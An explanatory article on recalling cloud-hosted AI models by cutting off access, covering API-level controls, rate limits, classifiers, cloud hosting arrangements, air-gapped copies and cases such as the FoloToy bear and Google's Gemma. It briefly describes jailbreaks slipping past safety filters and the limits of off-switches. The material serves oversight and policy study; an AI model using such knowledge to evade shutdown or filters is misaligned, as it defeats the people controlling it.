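# Recalling Cloud-Hosted AI Systems by Cutting Off Access

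## What it means to recall an AI system that runs on a server

Recalling a cloud-hosted AI system means taking it out of use by cutting off access to it. Most leading AI models run on servers owned by the developer or a partner company, and customers reach them over the internet. The developer can therefore recall a model by refusing requests, without collecting any devices. The fullest public case so far is the worldwide suspension of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from 12 June to 1 July 2026.

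At a US Senate hearing in 2023, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and Senator Richard Blumenthal discussed the need for ways to recall dangerous models from the market. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) cites that hearing as context for its own proposal, which gave the field the general term "deployment correction" for any restriction that a developer places on a released model in response to a danger. The mildest corrections block a single user or cap the number of requests per hour, and the most severe shut the model down. The proposal covers only models whose developer, or another company upstream of the customer, still controls access. O'Brien and colleagues consider such restrictions largely unenforceable for models that anyone can download.

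### How a hosted model reaches its users

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the software that runs them. Training determines the weights, and anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable computers. In a hosted service, also called AI-as-a-service, the weights stay on the provider's server, and customers use the model through an application programming interface (API). The customer's program sends a request to an endpoint (a network address where the service accepts requests) with a credential (a key or token that proves the request comes from a permitted account). The provider's software checks the credential, runs the model on the customer's text and sends back an answer. Because the customer never receives the weights, each new question needs a new request, which the provider can refuse.

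People often use a model through another company's product. Talking toys are an example, although they look self-contained. Most AI toys have no model inside them and instead send data over the internet to AI companies, which send responses back, according to NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* (2026). The family that bought the toy is a downstream user. It has no account with the AI company and may not know which model produces the answers.

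An AI company may not know whether a toy runs on its model. Alilo, a toymaker in Shenzhen, advertised a talking bunny as running on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. When Harding (2025) asked OpenAI about the bunny for *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, a representative replied that the company had no direct relationship with Alilo and had seen no API activity from Alilo's domain. OpenAI was still investigating whether the toymaker's traffic ran over its API.

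### Appliances, cars and models

When a manufacturer recalls a faulty toaster, it publishes a notice and offers a refund or a repair, but it cannot turn off the toasters already in people's kitchens. Each one remains dangerous until its owner hears of the recall and acts on it, and some owners never do.

Internet-connected cars have changed what "recall" means. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million vehicles in the United States because the controls on Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, did too little to prevent misuse by inattentive drivers. The remedy was an over-the-air software update. Owners did not have to visit a workshop and the cars stayed on the road, so "recall" here meant correcting a defect in place. However, each car still runs its own copy of the software and keeps the old version until it installs the update.

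With a hosted model there is no copy on the customer's side to update or collect. Once the provider refuses requests at the endpoint, the refusal binds every customer who depends on that endpoint, including those who never read the notice. The cut is also blunter than Tesla's update. A Tesla driver kept a modified Autopilot, whereas a customer whose requests fail gets nothing from the model unless a fallback, meaning another model or procedure, takes over. (A provider can also do something closer to the car repair, by adding a filter or removing a feature while the service continues.)

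When a developer stops accepting requests to a model, the weights stay where they were. O'Brien and colleagues list pulling a model from the market, powering off the machines that host it, and decommissioning it as separate measures. Decommissioning can extend to deleting data or physically destroying equipment. A developer that has only closed the endpoint can reopen it, so a temporary recall is practical for a hosted model, as it seldom is for a physical product such as a toaster.

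Moxie, an $800 companion robot for children, depended on remote servers. When its maker, Embodied, went out of business in 2024, the robots stopped working. According to Harding, parents had to tell their children that they would no longer be able to talk to the robot. A safety recall that cut off the same servers would have looked much the same to a child, although in this case no regulator ordered a shutdown and nobody came to collect the robots.

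### Recall, withdrawal and their neighbours

EU law distinguishes recall from withdrawal, terms that people use interchangeably in everyday speech. Article 3(16) of the AI Act, as reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 3 Definitions*, defines a recall as any measure that aims to return an AI system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use when deployers already have it. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for private purposes. Article 3(17) defines a withdrawal as a measure that aims to keep a system still in the supply chain from reaching the market.

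An API shutdown is a recall on this definition, because it disables the use of something customers already use. It is usually a withdrawal too, since closing the endpoint also keeps out new customers. The definition fits cutting off business customers better than cutting off households, because a parent with a talking bear is not a deployer. Article 3(16) also covers AI *systems*, while the Act separately defines a general-purpose *model* as something other companies can build into their systems, so calling the shutdown of a bare model a recall goes slightly beyond the article's wording.

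The Act's vocabulary is also not entirely consistent. In the official text as of 27 July 2026, the European Commission's *Article 20* requires the provider of a non-compliant high-risk system to bring it into conformity, "to withdraw it, to disable it, or to recall it", as appropriate. This lists disabling separately from recall, although Article 3(16) makes it one form of recall. The difference matters little for a hosted model, and the broader definition in Article 3(16) is more useful.

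Recent action against AI toys in the United States is an example of withdrawal without recall. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reported on 3 December that, according to the advocacy group Fairplay, Amazon had removed a number of children's chatbot toys from its website. California has passed a four-year moratorium, starting on 1 January 2027, on the manufacture and sale of certain chatbot toys for children under 16. New York's version lasts five years, begins on 22 February 2027 and applies to toys for children 12 and younger. A delisting or sales ban keeps more toys from reaching homes but does not affect toys that families already own, which keep working as long as a server responds to them.

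A suspension is a cut in access that the developer intends to reverse, and it can count as a recall while it lasts. Some removals turn out to be permanent. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta pulled Galactica after three days because it produced falsehoods. O'Brien and colleagues point out that neither had been available long enough for many other products to depend on it. They worry that companies will be more hesitant to pull a model that thousands of applications already use.

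Other interruptions can look the same to a customer whose requests have begun to fail:

- An outage is a failure that the provider did not choose and is trying to end.
- Retirement is the planned end of an old model, normally with notice, so that customers can move to its successor. The provider may have no safety concern about the model at all.
- A pause in training stops work on a model that is still in development. Models already on the market keep answering requests, so a pause in training recalls nothing.

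Unlike an outage or a retirement, a recall happens because someone has decided that continued use of the system is dangerous or unlawful. An error message may not include that reason, so customers may have to learn it from the provider's announcements.

### The FoloToy bear

FoloToy, a toymaker in Singapore, sold Kumma, a $99 teddy bear that conversed through a chatbot. In November 2025 the consumer group US PIRG Education Fund warned in its toy-safety report, *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), that AI toys can have disturbing conversations. The group had tested three AI toys, and Kumma did worst. Landymore explains in *AI Teddy Bear Back on the Market After Getting Caught* that the bear could run on more than one company's model and that the results differed by model. On a model from the French company Mistral, it said where to find knives, pills and matches,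 and explained step by step how to light a match. On OpenAI's GPT-4o, the default, it gave detailed explanations of sexual fetishes after simple but persistent prompting.

AFP's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare* reports that the testers had raised the subject of "kink" themselves and that some of their conversations lasted up to an hour. The tests therefore show what the bear could say, which was bad enough for a toy, but they give little evidence of how often a child would have heard it.

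Harding writes that OpenAI, which supplied the model, suspended the toymaker FoloToy a day after the report, on terms it did not disclose. "We suspended this developer for violating our policies," OpenAI said in a statement quoted in OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025). The suspension applied to one customer, and GPT-4o remained available to others. FoloToy took Kumma and its other AI toys off sale, its chief executive Larry Wang told CNN in *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended*. AFP's headline uses the word "recall", but the EU's term for stopping sales is "withdrawal".

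Neither step required anyone to return a bear. FoloToy's own account, *Building AI Toys for Families*, describes a voluntary pause in sales, an internal audit and new safeguards deployed through a "cloud-based control layer". It contains no offer to collect, refund or switch off the bears already in homes. It is unclear how those bears behaved in the meantime. A bear set to GPT-4o should have lost that model as soon as OpenAI refused FoloToy's requests. But FoloToy states that its toys do not rely on any single model provider by default, so a bear that lost one model could have kept talking by using another. The same design also has an advantage, because an update to the cloud layer can reach both old and new bears without any action by the owner.

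Sales resumed in late November, after what FoloToy described as a full week of review and testing. It is unclear which model the bear then used. Landymore, in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, found that owners could choose a model through a web portal, with options including GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking, then OpenAI's newest. Neither company had confirmed that OpenAI had restored access, so the headline overstated the evidence. AFP found that FoloToy's website instead said Kumma ran on a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Coze is a chatbot platform, not a model, so this does not identify the underlying model.

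When PIRG returned to the question in March 2026, FoloToy still advertised GPT-5.1, and OpenAI still maintained that it had revoked the toymaker's access. Landymore's *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* lists the possible explanations: FoloToy made a false claim about its product, opened a new account under another name, or used one of the models that OpenAI lets anyone download. The advertisement would still be false in the last case, because GPT-5.1 is not one of those models. A new account would not have been hard to get. PIRG's researchers signed up as developers with several AI companies, and only Anthropic asked whether they planned a product for minors. On three of the platforms, they built a simulated AI teddy bear in less than 15 minutes each. This makes it plausible that FoloToy got around the revocation, but is not evidence that it did so.

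When PIRG retested Kumma in December 2025, Harding reports, the bear no longer gave instructions for lighting matches or explained kinks. This improvement cannot be credited to OpenAI's suspension alone, because FoloToy had tightened its content rules in the same few weeks and had apparently changed the default model as well, and the retest cannot separate these effects. The suspension also could not have prevented the advice about matches that testers got while the bear was running on Mistral's model, which OpenAI did not control. It may still have helped by putting pressure on FoloToy, since a toymaker that has just lost its main supplier has a strong reason to fix its product.

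OpenAI's suspension of FoloToy applied only to that developer, so it did not affect other companies' toys, whether or not they shared Kumma's faults. After the suspension, Futurism found several teddy bears on Amazon that were still advertised as running on OpenAI's models, including Poe the AI Story Bear from the San Francisco startup PLAi.

OpenAI could truthfully report that it had cut off FoloToy's access while a parent could not tell which model was talking to the child, or whether it was safe. Assessing any recall of a hosted model therefore requires separate evidence on whether the service stopped and whether the harm stopped.

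## The points at which access can be cut

Instead of suspending FoloToy, OpenAI could have filtered the topics GPT-4o would discuss, capped the number of conversations per hour, or withdrawn GPT-4o altogether. These measures take effect at different points between the user's program and the server that holds the weights, and the point chosen largely determines how many people lose the service.

### Five groups of restrictions

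The standard list of such measures comes from O'Brien and colleagues, who compiled it in 2023, largely from earlier work on safety controls. They sort deployment corrections into five groups:

- User limits block particular people or groups, or admit only those on an approved list, called an allowlist.
- Frequency limits cap how many prompts people can submit in a given time, how many calls the model can make to other software, or how many users and applications it can have.
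- Capability limits filter the model's output, shorten the text it can take into account at once, or stop customers from fine-tuning it, which means training it further for a task of their own. The developer can also try to train a dangerous ability out of the model.
- Use limits forbid high-stakes applications, or keep the model from browsing the web and operating other software.
- Shutdown covers removal from the market, cutting the power, decommissioning, and a moratorium that lasts until independent reviewers approve the model's return.

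A developer can combine these measures. In one of two fictional cases described by O'Brien and colleagues, a company raises the hourly prompt cap on its model, and users start building autonomous agents, programs in which the model takes one step after another with little supervision. Journalists discover that some of these agents are running a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company brings back a cap for everyone except safety-critical customers on an allowlist, such as emergency services, and keeps it for several months while it identifies the culprits.

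Some corrections have to run automatically. A filter must stop a pathogen design before the text leaves the server, because a human reviewer would act too late. Others need a person, either because the monitoring has missed the problem or because the decision calls for deliberation. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to have mild measures as well as severe ones so that they will act early as a precaution.

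### The gateway and the credential

Suppose a student types a chemistry question into a tutoring app built on a hosted model. The app's server adds its instructions and credential, then sends the request to the model's provider, which runs a series of checks on it. Providers arrange these checks differently, and some checks also run on the answer, but a typical order begins at the network gateway.

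A gateway is the set of machines at the edge of a network that receives incoming traffic. It can reject a request before any AI system processes it. On Anthropic's own API, the network company Cloudflare rejects oversized requests before they reach the API servers, according to Anthropic's *Claude API errors*. A provider can also block a region at the gateway, because every request comes from an internet address and most addresses correspond to a rough location. A program that contacts OpenAI from an unsupported place gets error 403 and a message about its country, region or territory, according to OpenAI's *Error codes*. The same kind of check can instead admit only addresses on a customer's registered list. OpenAI requires customers to set up such a list before they use GPT-6 Cyber, its specialised security model.

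A user's location is an unreliable guide to who the user is. OpenAI's *I'm traveling to a different country and I can't access ChatGPT* warns customers from supported countries that they may have trouble logging in while traveling in unsupported ones. With the tutoring app, the provider sees the address of the app's server rather than the student's. A student in a blocked country could therefore reach the model through a server abroad, and a student in a permitted country would lose the app if the company rented its server in a blocked one. During a region block, the model keeps running for the rest of the world, and the provider only has to change its list of permitted places to undo the block.

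The provider next checks the credential. At both Anthropic and OpenAI, every program that uses a revoked key gets error 401. The student sees whatever the app displays when a request fails, perhaps only a spinning wheel. The tutoring company's other keys continue to work. Revocation is the right response to a stolen key, and the owner can recover by installing a new one. It does little against a customer who deliberately misuses the service, since that customer can normally create another key.

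### Accounts and rate limits

Each valid key belongs to an account, whose settings determine which models it may use. At this point the provider can cut off a whole organisation from one model or from all of them. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a classifier sorts GPT-5 requests by risk. If an organisation repeatedly reaches the high-risk thresholds, the API returns an error and OpenAI emails a warning. If the risky requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI ends the organisation's access to GPT-5. It can also block the account altogether. The tutoring company would then lose the service for all its students, while other companies' apps would keep using the same model.

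A provider can lift a suspension by changing the account's settings, although the customer may have to wait for a review. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes temporary suspensions for suspected cyber misuse, during which requests return the error code "cyber_policy". Customers who need access before a seven-day period ends can appeal to OpenAI's support staff. Account-level checks can also affect more than one product. OpenAI tells users of GPT-5.6 that recent activity in Codex, its coding tool, may affect their requests in ChatGPT if they use the same account for both.

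Allowlists rely on the same settings. Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for vetted security work, gives approved customers access to models with fewer restrictions. OpenAI switches this access on separately for each API project and each workspace. Such specific settings let a provider keep a service open to people it has vetted while closing it to everyone else.

Lowering a customer's rate limit is a milder measure that slows the service, and the provider can restore the old limit at any time. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of twenty ways to govern AI models while they run, reports that Anthropic's published limits range from 50 requests a minute for customers in Tier 1 to 4,000 in Tier 4. A customer that exceeds its limit gets error 429 and has to wait. An ordinary burst of traffic can cause the same error, so the customer may not realise that the provider has slowed it down on purpose.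 OpenAI applies its limits to organisations, not individual users, so one student running a script could use up the allowance of everyone else on the app.

Rate limits are useful against harms that depend on volume, such as mass-produced misinformation, but they offer little protection when a single answer is enough to cause harm.

### Filters, weaker models and features

A safety classifier lets the provider block one class of request and leave the rest available. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that when a classifier on Claude Fable 5 declines a request, the API returns status 200, which means success, and gives "refusal" as the reason for stopping. The response usually also names a policy area, such as "cyber" or "bio". A tutoring app that checks only for error codes would treat the refusal as a successful answer and might show the student an empty page.

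The provider can also pass the request to a weaker model, so the customer still gets an answer. In Anthropic's own apps this happens by default. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, flagged requests about offensive hacking go to Claude Opus 4.8 and those about biology go to Claude Opus 5. The app shows the user a notice and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. Companies that use the API have to set up the fallback themselves. Attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning get no fallback.

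O'Brien and colleagues had proposed a larger version of this step. If someone demonstrated that a model could help design a dangerous new pathogen, the developer would keep only safety-critical customers on it and move everyone else to the previous generation until engineers fixed the problem.

Providers can tighten or loosen a filter while the model runs, but filters also block innocent requests. Anthropic describes the safeguards on Fable as "intentionally broad" and does not recommend the Fable models for professional biology research. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a student who uploads a toxicology chapter may trigger a block without having typed anything suspicious. Claude Mythos 5 does not have Fable 5's classifiers, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, so its safety depends more on who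 gets access.

A classifier can interrupt an answer that has already begun, leaving the customer with a partial answer that Anthropic tells developers to discard. OpenAI sometimes avoids this by delaying the start of an answer until further checks are complete. A model may also keep working after a block is recorded. In its reference for safety alerts, OpenAI describes a field that shows whether the system registered a block on a request, but cautions that this "does not confirm that response execution stopped". That hardly matters if the model is answering a chemistry question, but it is a serious problem if the model is operating other software and deleting files.

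When the danger lies in a tool, such as web browsing or code execution, the provider can disable the tool and keep the model available for ordinary text requests. Requests that depend on the tool then fail. On the Claude API, a request that includes a tool the chosen model does not support returns a 400 error with the name of the rejected tool type. A provider can also withdraw a feature in stages. From 7 May 2026, organisations that had never used OpenAI's self-service fine-tuning could no longer start using it, while customers with existing fine-tuned models could keep using them until OpenAI retired the underlying models. OpenAI lists this change among its ordinary deprecations, but OpenAI could restrict a dangerous feature in the same way.

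### From a model's name to the machine

Each request names the model that should answer it, and the provider's software uses the name to find a server running the right version. Some names always lead to a recent version. According to its *Changelog*, OpenAI updated the model behind the name "chat-latest" on 24 June 2026. Developers who used that name got the new model without changing their programs. A provider could use the same mechanism to move customers back to an older, safer version, and many would notice only that the answers had changed.

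Other model names refer to one fixed version. If the provider removes such a name from its routing, every request for it fails, regardless of sender or purpose. Providers do this routinely when they retire old models. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for most of its generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require it to move faster. It shuts down fine-tuned versions together with their base model. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice, according to its *Model deprecations*. An emergency removal is the same step without the notice. The provider can reverse it by restoring the name if the weights are still loaded on its servers.

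Removing a model's name may close only one route to the model. OpenAI took GPT-4o out of ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, but it remained available through the API, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model* reported. OpenAI has set the API shutdown for 14 January 2027. Even after a shutdown date, OpenAI may let some developers pay for dedicated capacity and keep using a model. Cloud partners that operate models themselves set their own retirement dates, so access to their copies must be cut separately.

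A fallback to a weaker model may not help when the provider removes a model's name from the API. Anthropic's server-side fallback runs only when a safety classifier refuses a request, and the API returns rate-limit and server errors to the customer. A tutoring company that has prepared for refusals could therefore still lose its service when the provider withdraws the model.

The last point at which access can be cut is the server that holds the weights in its chips' memory. The student's requests already fail by this stage, but unloading the weights closes any forgotten route to the model, such as an internal test service, and frees the machines for other models. To restore the model, the provider has to reload the weights from storage, which takes longer than restoring a name. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 and has committed to preserving model weights, according to its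 *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. A retired model can therefore return years later.

Cutting the power makes sense when the provider no longer trusts its own software to carry out the other steps. It stops every program on the affected machines, including other customers' work and perhaps the monitoring that would show what had gone wrong. The student's app might get a timeout instead of a clear refusal. Any copy of the model on disk survives the power cut, and anyone with access to it could start the model on other machines, so the shutdown is permanent only if every copy is destroyed.

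### What providers offer in practice

Much of this list is now ordinary commercial technology. Ansari reviewed product documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and Amazon's in less depth, then rated twenty mechanisms on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Fifteen received the top rating, including access control, output filtering, regional restrictions, rate limits and an "inference-time off-switch" (inference is running a trained model to answer a request). Ansari defines the off-switch as documented procedures for limiting access after misuse, suspending a customer, retiring a model version with notice, and terminating the whole platform in a catastrophe.

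The top rating is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it requires only that a major provider uses the underlying technology commercially. Ansari finds that all four providers offer the off-switch in part. That finding rests on documents about suspending customers, revoking access to designated models and retiring old versions. Ansari mentions no provider's plan for terminating an entire platform. Retiring a model after months of notice shows that a company can stop serving it, but not that the company can do so within hours and without notice.

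Ansari also assessed each mechanism against twelve kinds of adversary, which differ in resources and role. The off-switch was adequate against two of them, partly adequate against five and inadequate against two, and the remaining three did not apply. None of the twenty mechanisms was adequate against a state-level organisation that runs the model itself. This is unsurprising, because each switch on the path is a command that the operator gives to its own machines, and an operator that wants to keep the model running will not give it.

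Controls outside the model have an advantage over safety training against people who can only send requests. Fine-tuning can remove a model's tendency to refuse, but these controls can survive it, as Ansari notes. A revoked key blocks a request no matter how the model would have answered.

### Why a narrow cut needs more information

A provider can remove a model version by name, but it can stop one dangerous user without cutting off everyone else only if it knows which requests come from that user. In the tutoring app, all the students' requests arrive under the company's key, so the provider may be unable to tell the students apart.

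OpenAI offers a remedy called the safety identifier, a code that the tutoring company attaches to each request to show which user sent it. The code can be a scrambled version of an email address, so that OpenAI does not learn the student's name. With these codes, OpenAI can respond to suspicious cyber activity by suspending one student, after warnings and a human review. Without them, it may suspend the whole organisation. The codes are optional, but OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends them for products with individual users. Some intermediaries can pass them along. Vercel's gateway, which connects apps to several AI companies, does so for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*, published by Vercel.

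An identifier links requests to an account in the app but does not reveal who holds the account, so a blocked student can open a new one unless the tutoring company prevents it. OpenAI also currently has no way to unblock an identifier it has blocked for a serious violation under its GPT-5 checks. A mistaken block on one student could therefore outlast the temporary suspension of a whole company.

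Proof of identity would help, but providers tend to ask only their direct customers for it. An analyst quoted in IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025) pointed out that OpenAI's ID check verifies organisations, not individual users. O'Brien and colleagues noted the same difficulty in 2023. To identify the people who use its customers' apps, a provider would need identity checks and agreements to share data.

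Nationality is harder to establish than identity. An internet address shows a user's rough location and a company's registration shows its country of business, but neither shows a user's nationality. This problem was central to the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026.

A request may also give no reliable sign of its purpose. An engineer fixing a software flaw and a thief can ask the same question about it. Anthropic and OpenAI both acknowledge that their cyber filters catch legitimate work. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* describes one response, a programme that gathers some of the missing information in advance by having security teams apply for access to more permissive models. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a plan to replace most account-level checks with checks on individual requests, which would make a user with one suspicious request less likely to lose access to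 the model for everything else.

Collecting better information reduces users' privacy. Ansari points out that monitoring individual queries affects users much more directly than monitoring the training of a model. OpenAI has agreed not to retain some customers' content, and it adds checks on each of these customers' requests as it arrives.

Whether a provider should cut off access depends partly on whether it can identify who is misusing the system. Suppose that one of the app's 10,000 students is using it to cause harm of size H, and that each student who loses the app loses a benefit worth c. If the provider can identify the culprit, it can prevent the harm by cutting off one person, for a loss of c. Otherwise it has to cut off all 10,000, which is worthwhile only if H is greater than 10,000c. A provider that can't identify the culprit will therefore tend to tolerate small harms that it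 could otherwise have stopped, and to cut everyone off when the possible harm is grave.

In O'Brien and colleagues' second fictional case, a company cuts off all access to its model for a related reason. People use a leaked rival model to write inputs that get past the company's filters, and the company's model begins to give out instructions for an airborne form of rabies. The company considers keeping the service open for allowlisted customers and safety testers, but decides against it because attackers could use the leaked model to break into approved accounts, and the allowlist would then no longer keep them out.

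### Three faults and the smallest cut for each

Imagine a provider called Calder, with 2,000 business customers and a model called Calder 3. In a single week it discovers three problems.

A marketing firm is using the model to write fraudulent investment offers. If Calder revoked the firm's key, the firm could make a new one, so Calder suspends the firm's account, which doesn't affect the other 1,999 customers. If the culprit had been one user of an app that the firm ran, and the firm had supplied user identifiers, Calder could have blocked that user without affecting the firm's other users.

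Calder also learns that the tool the model uses to run code has begun deleting customers' files. The fault affects anyone who uses the tool, so suspending particular accounts would achieve little, and a lower rate limit would only slow the losses. Calder disables the tool for everyone and stops any jobs already running. Customers who need the tool get an error, but the model still answers questions in text. Once engineers have repaired the tool, Calder can switch it back on without changing the model.

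Then testers find that the newest version, Calder 3.2, gives anyone detailed help with making a pathogen if they use a certain jailbreak, a way of getting round its safeguards. The jailbreak is circulating online. Calder cannot use the narrowest remedy, blocking only the dangerous requests, because the jailbreak disguises them so well that Calder's classifier misses them. It also cannot tell which customers might try the jailbreak. It therefore has to remove version 3.2 from routing for all of them. It has no reason to cut the power, because the removal works and the same machines can run other models.

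Calder wants to move its customers back to version 3.1, which most of them used until the week before. This helps only if 3.1 resists the same jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues say a developer may also withdraw earlier versions when it is unsure whether going back would solve the problem. Until Calder has tested 3.1, the smallest reliable step is to cut off access to both versions.

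## Copies that the developer cannot switch off alone

Calder could end all use of version 3.2 by removing a name from its routing, because every copy ran on Calder's own servers. Many real models also run on someone else's machines. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to keep control over access to their models and to take particular care when a partner holds the weights.

### Five routes to the user

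A model can reach its users in five main ways, listed here from the most control for the developer to the least:

1. **The developer's own service.** The developer runs the model and can refuse any request without asking anyone.
2. **A product built on the developer's API.** The product's maker has no weights, so the product loses the model as soon as the developer refuses its requests.
3. **A cloud marketplace.** Customers use the model through an account with a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The developer's control depends on which company operates the model.
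4. **A private installation.** The model runs on machines that the customer controls. If the installation is air-gapped, meaning that it has no connection to outside networks, the developer cannot reach it at all.
5. **Downloadable weights.** Anyone can copy the model and run it, and the developer may not know who has done so.

GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, offers other companies' models. On 12 June 2026, following Anthropic's announcement, GitHub suspended Claude Fable 5 across all versions of Copilot and kept the other Claude models available (GitHub, 2026). Companies on Copilot's business plans also controlled access themselves, since an administrator had to enable Fable 5 before employees could use it. Some products get their model from a supplier other than the developer, so a product that buys Claude through Amazon could keep working after Anthropic had closed its own API.

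### Who runs Claude on the three big clouds

Amazon, Google and Microsoft each sell access to Anthropic's models under two arrangements. The company that bills the customer often does not operate the model.

| Service | Who operates the model | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | Amazon, at Anthropic's request or on its own decision |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic; Amazon can block its customers' access |
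| Google Cloud, Google-managed | Google | Google, at Anthropic's request or on its own decision |
| Google Cloud, Anthropic-managed | Anthropic | Anthropic; Google can block its customers' access |
| Microsoft Foundry, hosted on Azure | Anthropic, on Microsoft's infrastructure | Anthropic; Microsoft can block access or stop the machines |
| Microsoft Foundry, hosted on Anthropic | Anthropic, on its own infrastructure | Anthropic; Microsoft can block its customers' access |

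Bedrock belongs to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. According to AWS's *Data protection*, a developer delivers its model to AWS, which copies the software for running and training it into an account that the Bedrock team owns and operates. Each developer has one such account per region but cannot access it. Anthropic therefore cannot remove a dangerous model from Bedrock on its own. It has to ask AWS, and their contract determines whether and how quickly AWS must comply.

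Anthropic does operate Claude Platform on AWS, which customers also reach through Amazon. In its comparison of the two services, AWS recommends Bedrock to organisations that need AWS to run the model, to be the only company processing their data, or to meet certain government security standards. Some of the most sensitive customers therefore probably depend on a copy that Anthropic cannot switch off.

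Google Cloud offers a similar choice. Under the Google-managed arrangement, formerly part of Vertex AI, Google runs the model, so it must have a working copy of the weights. Google also controls rate limits and retirement dates, according to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*.

Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* explains that in Foundry, by contrast, Anthropic operates the model whether it is hosted on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, or on Anthropic's own infrastructure, and that Foundry follows Anthropic's retirement schedule. Some Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models can run on Azure, but the Fable and Mythos models run only on Anthropic's infrastructure. Because Anthropic operates them all, it can stop any Claude model in Foundry without Microsoft's help. Microsoft can also cut customers off, because their requests go to an Azure address and their credentials come from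 Microsoft's systems.

A developer also sees less of what happens on a copy that a cloud company runs. Developers cannot read the prompts, answers or logs on Bedrock, and Google Cloud promises not to share customers' prompts to partner models, or the responses, with third parties. A developer might therefore miss misuse that would justify a recall, and the cloud company may notice it first. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes automated checks that can look for violations of both AWS's terms and the developer's.

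Developers can negotiate for more visibility. Anthropic made Fable 5 available in GitHub Copilot on the condition that it could keep prompts and outputs for up to 30 days to run its safety classifiers. GitHub's other Claude models had no such requirement.

### Private and air-gapped installations

A private installation may still leave the weights under a cloud company's control. Google Cloud lets customers deploy some partners' models themselves but, unlike with open models, does not let them export the weights. Google could therefore shut down these copies. An air-gapped installation prevents this unless the cloud company also runs the isolated site.

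A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense centered on how much control a developer keeps over such a copy. Anthropic's policies forbid using Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. After the two sides disagreed over these limits, the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. The government argued that Anthropic could disrupt military operations by turning Claude off or sending it harmful updates, according to *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026). Ramasamy, who gave a declaration for Anthropic, replied that the company had no back door or remote "kill switch" and that its staff could not log into the department's systems to modify the model.

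In an April filing with a federal appeals court, Anthropic repeated that it could not manipulate Claude once the Pentagon had deployed it on classified networks, Newsday (2026) reported. Anthropic also told the court that it could not see how the military used the model, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), and that the Pentagon could test models before deploying them.

Anthropic had an interest in saying this, because it was trying to overturn the designation. But the claim fits how an air gap works, since a shutdown command sent from outside cannot reach the machine. Anthropic could refuse to supply new versions, but the old one would keep running. The Pentagon's own operators would have to remove it and reconfigure the data they feed into models, among other changes. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported in February that the work would probably take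 at least three months.

The Pentagon's objection would also apply to any safety recall. A developer that can switch off a dangerous model can also switch off, for any reason, a model that soldiers or doctors rely on. A customer that needs the model in an emergency may therefore refuse to buy one that the developer can switch off.

### The limit of removal: Google's Gemma

Gemma is a family of Google models with downloadable weights. In autumn 2025, a Gemma model generated false allegations of sexual misconduct against US senator Marsha Blackburn. Google then removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where developers try out its models. OECD's *Google Suspends Gemma AI After Defamation Incident Involving U.S. Senator* (2025), an entry in an AI incident database dated 31 October, describes the removal as a response to the senator's demand for accountability.

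Google gave a somewhat different reason. In a post dated 1 November, it said that non-developers had been asking Gemma factual questions in AI Studio, a use it had never intended (quoted in Android Central's *Google shelves Gemma AI after it spat out a bogus claim*, 2025). Two days later, Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025) reported that developers could still reach the model through Google's API.

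Removing Gemma from AI Studio made sense for Google's stated purpose. Casual users could no longer open AI Studio and ask Gemma about a politician, and few of them would download a model to do so. However, Gemma could still produce the same falsehoods elsewhere.

Blackburn (2025) made this objection in a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, on 19 November. She wrote that developers had already put the same weights into hundreds of applications and could continue to distribute variations of the model. She was right that closing AI Studio had no effect on those copies. But she also demanded that Google shut its models down completely until it could control them, and Google had no way to shut down the copies of Gemma that people had already downloaded. It could have closed its API, taken down its own download pages and asked other websites to do the same, which would have made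 new copies harder to find but would not have disabled existing ones.

Blackburn pointed out that Gemini, Google's main hosted model, did not invent allegations when asked the same question. Google could use what it had learned from Gemini to build a better Gemma, but people with the old version would have to choose to replace it.

People kept downloading Gemma after the incident. Blackburn's letter said that more than 200 million people had downloaded it, but that figure more likely counts downloads, since one person can download a model many times. Gemma had passed one billion downloads by 20 August 2026, according to Google's announcement, *Inside the Gemmaverse* (Farabet and Lacombe, 2026). Not all of these copies are still in use, and Google has no reliable way to count the ones that are.

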